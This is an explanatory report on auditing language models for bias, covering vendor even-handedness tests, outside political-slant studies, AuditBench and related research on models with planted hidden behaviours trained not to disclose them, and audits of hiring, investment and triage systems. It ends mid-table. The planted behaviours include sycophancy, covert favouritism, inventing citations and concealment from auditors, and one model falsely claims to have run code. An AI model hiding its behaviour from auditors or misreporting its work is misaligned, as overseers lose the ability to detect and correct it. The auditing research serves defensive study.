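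According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for three newer models in October. The site ran its own test with 36 pairs of mirrored prompts and a judge from another company, and the two Claude models it tried were even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. That is too few pairs to confirm the 99% figure, because a model that was even-handed only 90% of the time would still pass at least 34 of 36 in about 29% of such tests.

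With scores this high, the test can hardly distinguish one new model from another. Anthropic can still use it to detect whether a future model gets worse, but further progress would require harder questions or a different definition. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the US midterm elections, refers to the 2025 test but gives no new scores.

### Outside measurements

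Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, measured political slant by public perception. In their 2025 survey, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements comparing anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Participants rated Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

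In June 2026, Schaul (2026) reused the questions for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asking six newer models for answers of no more than 30 words. He read each answer and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. He asked each model every question five times to check that the results were stable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. For example, it supported abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care.

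The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that, among the other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. The test had about 30 questions, so the three-point gap between Claude and Grok amounts to a single answer. The sixth model, Arya, comes from the right-wing social media site Gab, which advertises its conservative principles. Arya gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Gab wanted a conservative model but had apparently released one that often argued for left-leaning positions. The company did not comment.

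Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a third test, run by the design studio Convovo. The researchers asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections and told them to name one candidate, which ruled out a balanced answer. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%.

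| Test | What it counts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI (later SpaceXAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Pairs of requests that the model treats even-handedly | GPT-5: 89% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 94% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Grok 4: 96% |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Short answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5: 80% | Claude Opus 4.8: 43% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7% | Grok 4.3: 40% |
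| Convovo, October 2026 | Choices between two parties' candidates | GPT-6.1 Sol: 97% Democratic | Not tested | Not tested | Grok 4.7: 92% Republican |

The tests used different versions of the models, so some of the differences may reflect real changes in the models. Still, Google did better than OpenAI in Anthropic's test, the Post's test and the survey, so the ranking does not seem to depend much on the method. The apparent size of the problem does depend on it. A developer could read 89% to mean that a few answers need work, while a reader of the Post would conclude that the company's model takes one side nearly all the time.

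The companies objected to the outside tests. OpenAI and Google told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic replied that Claude usually has more room to add context. That is a reasonable objection to the test's 30-word limit, since a model that would present both sides in three paragraphs may have to drop one. But a model that nearly always drops the same side still has a systematic preference, and people do ask chatbots for short answers. OpenAI objected that the Convovo study used the interface for programmers and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

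### Which answer counts as neutral

Some of the disagreement is about which views are legitimate, not how to measure bias. Schaul asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for its resources, and only Gemini gave an argument in favour. The Post's test counts this as balance and counts an answer that only opposes conquest as left-leaning. OpenAI's test penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so a model could reject conquest outright and still count as objective. In that test, the company's own rules determine whether conquest is a legitimate view.

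A similar problem is that, as The Decoder points out, right-leaning positions on some of the Post's topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a balanced answer could be less accurate. Hall told Schaul that most political questions are different because answering them requires values as well as facts. Both points can be true for different questions, but a single percentage for 30 questions combines the two kinds.

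Evaluators also interpret refusals differently. Brookings, a US think tank, gave chatbots two political quizzes and found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. It treated this as evidence that their safeguards against taking sides were working. Anthropic's test measures refusals as a possible sign of bias, and OpenAI's penalises refusals without a valid reason. The same refusal could therefore improve a model's result on one test and worsen it on another.

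The survey judges slant by the opinion of the American public in 2025, rather than by a company's rules or a judge model. An answer that Americans perceive as neutral might seem conservative in Sweden. Perceptions of slant are good evidence of whether people will trust a chatbot, and Schaul notes that participants preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. But these perceptions are weaker evidence of whether the chatbot treats the arguments fairly.

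Results can also change when the standard stays the same. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. He used 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details. Most of the models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but their positions depended strongly on the language, the answer format and the wording of the instructions. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's criteria in several languages and found that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. Anthropic's published results mainly concern US politics, and OpenAI's detailed evaluation used American English, so good scores in these evaluations may not hold for other countries.

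### Slant that depends on the user

People who use ChatGPT regularly often have its memory on, which lets it draw on their earlier conversations. Fixed test questions can't measure how this affects political answers, because the questions come without a user's history. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study in which 160 Americans each asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off, in the last days before the midterms. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) and were not told whether memory was on.

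ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, so the researchers asked twice with each setting. This let them compare the gap between a personalised answer and an ordinary one with the gap between two ordinary answers. The gap between personalised and ordinary answers was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. These preliminary results support part of OpenAI's objection to the Convovo study. When people asked for voting advice in the real product, the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers.

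The shift towards the user's party is too small to recognise in a single answer. It came mainly from what the answers emphasised, while the sources and tone hardly changed. It also largely cancels out in an average over all users, because answers to Democrats and Republicans move in opposite directions. A developer who checked only the average slant could find almost no change even though each side was hearing slightly more of what it already believed. OpenAI could look for the shift in its own traffic by comparing answers with memory on and off, as the researchers did, but it would need to know or infer users' politics to tell whether the answers had moved towards their party.

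## Audits of models with a bias planted in advance

OpenAI found its models' goblins, but nobody knows how many other habits its checks missed. Audits of ordinary models all have this problem. The detection rate of an audit is

biases found / (biases found + biases missed)

and for an ordinary model, the number missed is unknown. An auditor who reports ten biases may have found all of them or only a tenth.

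Researchers can test whether auditors detect a bias by planting one. They train a known behaviour into a model and give the model to auditors who do not know what the behaviour is. The researchers can then count how often the auditors fail to identify it. They often call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

In a 2025 Anthropic test, four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Three teams, all with access to the training data, worked out what was wrong with it. This is encouraging for developers, who have such data, but four attempts on one model are too few to show how often audits fail.

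### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested audits on a larger scale. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Several of these are biases, including:

- flattering the user in every conversation
- giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and normal feedback to everyone else
- subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy
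- expressing scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up

Others are closer to misconduct, such as inventing citations.

All the models in the main experiments started as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Half learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The researchers then told every model that it was PRISM-4. They also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

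The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the model under test until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A judge model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

Allowing ten guesses makes the standard generous, because a run counts as a complete success even if nine of them are wrong. The success rate therefore doesn't penalize false alarms. In a real audit, somebody would have to test all ten guesses, for example with counterfactual pairs. An investigator might also guess a common fault, such as flattery, without any evidence. Running the same investigation on an unmodified model would show how often that happens.

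### Conversation and better prompts

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it used conversation alone. It found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. It rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, which appears only when a user claims to work at the company.

Sheshadri and colleagues then added one tool at a time. Three of the tools drew text out of a model in unusual ways. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a message. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there.

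| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three tools helped only when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and returned all the results. In user sampling, the audited model writes messages as a user. It invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as people in its training conversations had done. The investigator then made the same claim and saw the difference in treatment. Batches of user sampling exposed the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker non-disclosure training.

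None of these tools requires access to the model's internals, but an outsider may still be unable to use some of them. The researchers say that most programming interfaces allow roughly what plain conversation does, and some of the better tools need closer control over the text that reaches the model.

### Reading a model's internals

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the activation h. Auditors use white-box tools to try to turn h into something they can understand, or to change h and see the effect.

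The simplest is the logit lens, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as treating an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer. A model normally converts its final activation into a score for every token by multiplying it by a matrix W. The logit lens applies the same step early:

scores = W × normalised h

The highest-scoring tokens suggest what the model is representing at that point. If "regulation" scores highly while the model answers an unrelated question, that may be a clue to the planted bias.

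Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to describe preference data, can also break an activation into a few recognisable parts:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction with a label, such as "AI governance", and each a is the strength of that feature.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained further to answer questions about activations in plain language. Its makers train it on questions whose answers they know, such as what a hidden instruction said. It can then describe new activations, but its descriptions may be wrong.

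Steering changes the model's activations. The researchers recorded the activations for an honest response and a dishonest one, and subtracted the second from the first to get a direction v. They then added a multiple of v while the model was answering:

h_new = h + 0.75v

The investigator saw the steered answer beside the normal one. Another version used a direction that pushed the model towards admitting its behaviour.

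These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from descriptions and received the weaker non-disclosure training. On the equivalent models that had learned from examples, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger non-disclosure training, white-box tools lowered the investigator's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

Tools that read a model's internals could still be decisive in particular cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But the investigator also succeeded in 15 runs with batches of prefilling or text completion, which don't require access to the internals.

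### Examples and descriptions

How a model had learned its behaviour mattered more than most of the tools did. Batches of text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from descriptions. The tool's average over all four equally large groups was 58.0%, so its average on the two groups that had learned from examples must have been

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%

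The best tool in the study therefore missed the behaviour in more than two thirds of these runs.

The likely reason is that a model trained on descriptions has learned sentences that state what it does, and an auditor can get the model to produce them by having it continue the right kind of document. A model trained on examples has learned the habit without any such sentences. Either the model must describe the habit itself, or the auditor must happen on a situation where the model shows it. Atkinson and colleagues found that models learn to describe their habits late, if at all. The success of text completion on models trained on descriptions fits this explanation, though AuditBench does not test it directly.

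Ordinary biases mostly resemble the harder case. Preference data consists of examples and doesn't include documents stating that raters like bullet points or that a model should approve loan applications from members of one religion more often. Widely discussed biases such as sycophancy are partial exceptions, because a model's training data may include articles on chatbots that describe them. For a bias that nobody has written about, the 31.4% figure is a better guide than the 58.0% figure.

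### From evidence to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour, separately from whether the investigator succeeded. Some tools did well at producing evidence but poorly at helping the investigator succeed, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator sometimes made little use of its tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could use text completion on one input at a time, it never did. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

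Misleading evidence also distracted the investigator from productive questions. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued those instead. It probed the model about a third as often with Petri's transcripts as without them, and in half of the runs where it read the summaries, it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as a drive for self-preservation.

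In other runs the investigator had good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. An auditor of an ordinary model has to work out which of many possible biases the evidence supports, and this is much harder than recognising evidence for a known bias. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might narrow this gap.

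### Later methods

Several newer methods compare a model with the base model it was trained from. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes the difference between the two models' weights and keeps only its strongest direction, on the theory that the planted behaviour is concentrated there. This greatly improved detection in AuditBench models that had learned the behaviour from descriptions of it, but detection stayed near the baseline in those that had learned from examples.

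Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the scores that the two models give each possible next token v after a piece of ordinary web text x:

difference = tuned score(v | x) − base score(v | x)

The researchers then listed the tokens whose probability training had most often raised. In a test on models with planted biases, one pass of this method found tokens related to about a third of the biases. Because the researchers knew the full list of biases, they could also see that the method had missed the rest.

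In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of Llama with known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviour. On AuditBench models not used in the add-on's training, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool. These figures predate the correction of a fault in the benchmark's training data, so the 59% is not comparable with the 58.0% for text completion. A reconstruction of the model from Anthropic's 2025 test described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours with the add-on and two without it.

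A bias that was already in the base model is harder for all these methods to detect. Subtracting one model from the other removes any bias they share, so the comparison could not reveal a preference like the one for "Love" or "Freedom" that reward models inherit. Shenoy and colleagues tested a version of this problem with two behaviours. Their add-on described the behaviours in 22–26% of answers when the researchers planted them after training the add-on, but in only 8–10% when they had been there from the start.

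### Planted preferences and social biases

No racial or gender bias was planted in AuditBench's models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) planted three demographic biases in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answered medical questions. One bias made the model diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, another made it choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third made it choose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers varied the training method and audited 163 of the resulting models three times each. They gave the auditor, again a language model, ten biased answers, which made the task easier than a real audit. A judge then rated the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5.

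The auditor identified the racial bias most successfully and the age bias least. All the white-box tools helped with race, but steering lowered the average rating for age by 0.21 points. Without white-box tools, the best predictor of success was how often a model openly used the bias in its stated reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). The auditor therefore seems to have relied heavily on what the models wrote. An audit that does this would probably miss biases like the ones Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions, which the models seldom cited in their reasoning.

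In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a commercial preference for Fanta and a harmless one for owls. They used a form of subliminal learning and picked model versions that showed the preference only when its subject came up. Two automated auditors, Petri and the AuditBench investigator, then looked for the preference in 30 sessions each, without knowing its subject.

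The researchers also tried to make the preference easier to find. They attached a small add-on to the unmodified base model and trained the add-on to imitate the suspect model on ordinary instructions. It was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it copied the most consistent one, the planted preference. The combined model then mentioned Fanta or owls where the suspect model would not have.

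| Planted preference | Petri, before and after | AuditBench investigator, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Owls | 37%, 70% | 13%, 30% |
| Fanta | 33%, 100% | 17%, 67% |

Larger add-ons worked much less well, apparently because they also copied the changes that hid the preference. The method may be especially suited to biases planted this way, although the researchers report similar gains in some other settings.

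Before this step, the auditors missed the preference in most sessions, although a single question about soft drinks might have exposed it. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team planted a behaviour and another searched for it. Audits of language models were likewise effective only with hints about where to look.

### Whether planted biases resemble natural ones

Planted biases may be easier to detect than those a model learns in ordinary training. Researchers plant them by briefly training a model on one subject, which can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. A bias learned from millions of mixed examples may be more diffuse. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit as a result.

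Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a bias affects its detection. They used seven methods to train small models to show one of three quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each version showed its quirk about equally often. With an activation oracle, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure fell to 10.8% for the most realistic versions, which were trained on data from the model's original preference training with the quirk worked in. It was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers, as many commercial models learn from earlier ones.

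Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another. Wang, Bau and Wallace also found that more realistic models could reveal either more or less of their bias. Models with the racial bias revealed more of it when they kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias revealed less when they kept more of their general ability to converse. The detection rate for planted biases is therefore not a dependable estimate of the rate for natural ones, or even a guaranteed upper limit on it.

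There is some evidence that methods can carry over. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, suspected that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has a tendency towards it. They trained models on open examples of a behaviour while letting only a fraction p of the adjustable weights change, and calculated

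recovered share = behaviour after training fraction p / behaviour after training all

The method separated seven AuditBench models from an unmodified one. It also worked on a natural fault in Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. With 5% of the weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for that fault and 0.00 for two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. The auditor must already suspect the behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

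The main argument for planted biases is that nothing else allows researchers to count misses, and without that count a clean result is hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain kind of bias, and an audit detects such biases with probability d. If the auditor follows up every guess and none holds up, the chance that the bias is there anyway is

0.5(1 − d) / (0.5(1 − d) + 0.5)

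If an audit with a detection rate of 58% finds no bias, the chance that the model is biased falls from 50% to 30%. With a detection rate of 31%, it falls only to 41%, so the audit should hardly change a developer's beliefs.

Natural biases can also be much weaker than planted ones. One of the medical models with the age bias gave the biased answer in nearly three quarters of the relevant cases, or about seven times in ten. Ten answers would be too few to reveal a gap of 3.7 percentage points like Claude Sonnet 4's religious bias. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends that auditors decide in advance on the smallest effect they want to detect, and report a negative result as inconclusive if the test was too small to detect an effect of that size.

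Researchers could measure that limit by planting the same bias at several strengths. Wang, Bau and Wallace already have a way to weaken one, by averaging the weights of the biased model with those of its base:

new weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × biased weights

In the model with the age bias, the behaviour was as strong at q = 0.8 as at full strength, but fell below the researchers' threshold at q = 0.6 and lower. An auditor could lower q until a planted loan bias was only about four percentage points, then count how often the audit still found it.

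## Outside audits of systems in use

Unlike researchers who plant a bias, outsiders who audit a commercial system do not know whether there is one to find, and they can usually only send the system inputs and record the outputs. Most start by suspecting a known type of bias, such as racial bias in hiring, and test for it with a method that economists developed to study human employers.

### Matched applications

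In a 2004 experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs, some with distinctively White names and others with distinctively Black names. Applicants with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a gap of 1.6 points in a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies.

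The method works even better on language models than on employers. An employer who received the same CV twice under different names would notice, so researchers have to vary the CVs and average over many of them. A model has no record of earlier applications unless someone supplies one, so an auditor can resend the same CV with only the name changed, creating the counterfactual pair described in earlier sections.

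Gao and colleagues applied it to 14 models and 6,007 real US job adverts. They wrote four pairs of applications for nearly every advert, 24,024 in all, and asked each model whether to give the applicant a phone interview, yes or no. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, chose just the White applicant in 953 pairs and just the Black applicant in 443. The gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

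which is larger than the gap in the more recent experiment with human employers. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

*Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial face-analysis systems by gender and skin type. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) found that the three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

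Auditors can also run matched tests that vary the speaker's voice. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) put spoken comprehension questions to two commercial voice systems in different voices, keeping the words and speaking style the same. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% correctly when the voice had a General American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. The other system's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 89.8%. The error rate nearly doubled in both systems, but a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen a figure of around 90%.

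### Averages that hide subgroups

An average can also hide a bias in a hiring tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions by the algorithms of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

The pymetrics algorithms assess applicants by their play in 12 or 16 online games, not by their CVs. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then recommends applicants who play like the employees.

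US regulators use a rule of thumb for such tools, which compares how often each group gets through:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio of two groups' selection rates below 0.8, if statistically significant, counts as adverse impact and can prompt an investigation. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so the tool passes. Researchers at pymetrics had reported a similar result.

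However, employers fill one position at a time, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that the tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 (10.6%) of the 772 positions with enough data. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The tool had an adverse impact on Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group in those positions, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

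In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explains how results for all jobs combined can differ from results for each job, using the example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Suppose each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, and the model recommends 60% of Black and 45% of White applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40% and 55% for finance jobs. Both groups then have an overall selection rate of 50%, which gives an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.73.

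The real data were less symmetrical than this. Only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on White applicants, so the average mostly diluted a bias in one direction with many positions where the gap was small. Grouping the positions by occupation was not enough to reveal the bias either, since almost every group passed.

Auditors can divide the data only so far, because small groups give noisy results. For a position with 30 Black and 30 White applicants, the difference in selection rates would have to be about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. To confirm that the ratio of selection rates is just under 0.8, an auditor would need about 140 applicants from each group. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, which made the groups even smaller. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they missed some affected positions.

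The researchers compared groups rather than matched cases. They had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they cannot say whether the tool wrongly rejected anyone. Adverse impact can start a legal investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

### Models that change after the audit

Audit results can go out of date because the company that runs a model can change it the day after the test. To measure how quickly this happens, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls to models from five companies.

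Each model played a venture capital investor who read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins, and three of the six universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua). Facchini reports each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

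Only one of the four models from 2025 was still available under its old name a year later. It was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a fixed date in its name.

| Effect on the amount GPT-4.1 invested | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university, against other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder, against male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, against White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
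| Chinese university, against US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, against US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from €16,950 to €12,966 between the two years. The prompts were identical, so the change did not come from the test. It was also much larger than the change over the following five weeks.

Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed significantly (p = 0.005). But no single change passed the strictest test, which checks whether the result would hold for names beyond the 36 in the study. Only six of those names were French, so even thousands of calls cannot show how the model treats French founders in general. The software also kept no record in 2025 of which model had answered, so Facchini relies on the program's code to identify it. The evidence that the model changed is still good, but the evidence about any one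 bias is weaker.

According to Facchini, OpenAI states in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Google now answers requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The elite advantage was 0.41 in the older model and 0.61 in the newer one. An employer relying on an audit of the older model could not tell from the responses that the audit no longer applied.

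The bias can also move to a different part of the decision when a model is updated. DeepSeek V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor, V4 Pro, funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, the elite founders' advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. The overall bias more than doubled, but an auditor who checked only the size of the investments would have concluded that it had shrunk by about two thirds.

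Facchini argues that the whole class of models shares the bias, but that an audit result applies only to the date of the audit. In all 16 runs, every model favoured founders from elite universities. Facchini does not claim that this is unfair, since an elite degree may be a reasonable thing for an investor to consider. Over a longer period, though, a bias can change direction, as the racial gap did between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the later models that Gao and colleagues tested. A preference that appears in most writing about start-ups may last longer than one that developers are trying to remove.

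Customers may get little warning before a company retires a model. No company in the study promised a year's notice, and the promises that existed were in documentation the company could edit, not in contracts. OpenAI's policy was six months' notice for models like GPT-4.1, but it gave three. Mistral also gave three months instead of six.

The obvious response is to repeat the audit whenever the model changes, and regularly in case it has changed unannounced. A quick check with a few hundred calls is not enough. If an auditor makes N calls each time, split evenly between two groups, the standard error of d is about 2/√N. The smallest change that the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting is then about

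2.8 × √(4/N + 4/N) ≈ 8/√N

This is about 0.11 with 5,400 calls, the number in each of Facchini's runs, and about 0.35 with 500 calls. The larger figure is more than three times the fall in GPT-4.1's elite advantage.

### Parts tested apart from the whole

Companies increasingly combine several models, and an auditor may test each one without testing the combination. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied teams of models that decide how urgently an emergency patient needs care. Hospitals do not use these experimental systems, but the cases came from the records of 120 real patients.

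Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first answered independently, then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers into a decision. The researchers tried five models and four ways of organising the discussion. They ran each case with the patient described as Black and again as White, changing nothing else.

Before any discussion, changing the patient's race changed the urgency score in 6–11% of readings, usually making it more urgent when the patient was Black. After discussion, the final decisions still gave Black patients more urgent care on average in all 20 combinations of model and team structure. The gaps were small, at most 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale.

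The researchers also conclude that every model has at least one team structure that amplifies its bias, but the evidence for this is weaker. The table shows their results for Mistral.

| Who reads whose answers | Gap in the first, independent answers | Gap in the team's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| Each reads two neighbours | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Each reads only the one before | 0.086 | 0.053 |
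| All communicate through one member | 0.056 | 0.025 |

The first answers came before any discussion, so the team structure could not have affected them, and the variation in their gap, from 0.022 to 0.086, must be random. Most of the differences between structures are no larger than this, so the direction of the bias is much better established than the effect of any structure on its size.

At the final step, telling the model to be fair or removing every mention of race from what it read changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the earlier answers already contained the bias in the form of ordinary clinical numbers. Asking every member to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. In a further test, two models explained their decisions, and none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race. Leaving race out of the description from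 the start removes the gap, because the two versions are then identical.

An audit of the separate models would have detected the racial bias, since matched cases would have exposed it, and in the right direction, in any of the five models. But it could have missed a difference by sex. The models showed no bias between men and women when tested alone, but in teams that communicated through one member, a gap in orders for scans appeared during the discussion. In all ten cases where that gap moved, it moved in favour of men. The gap had disappeared by the final decision, so it would have affected patients only if the hospital had acted on the intermediate answers.

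Hiring offers a clearer case of harm from a combination. An algorithm that rejects 41.8% of applicants, the average at pymetrics, looks unremarkable. If ten such algorithms made independent decisions, the chance that all ten would reject the same person would be

0.418^10 ≈ 0.0002

or one in about 6,000. Among people who applied to ten positions, Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% were rejected by all of them. These people may have been weaker applicants than most, but there is also a mechanical reason. The company reuses each person's game results for 330 days, so similar models keep judging the same performance. No audit of a single model could reveal this pattern.

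The whole system also includes the people who use it. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI. Their choices showed little bias when they had no recommendations, but they copied the system's bias when it gave them biased ones. A company therefore can't assume that a manager who makes the final decision will correct the model's bias.

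### Why audits disagree on the direction of bias

Audits of hiring have reported biases for and against the same groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question could explain the conflicting results. Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

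Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five recent models. Each model rated the same applicant profiles one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions on them and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction, and the reversal did not appear. The researchers could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the largest in Lukk's study for hiring, but their test was not sensitive enough to do so for lending or emergency care.

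The table sets this result beside others on race and hiring.

| Audit | Task | Applicants favoured |
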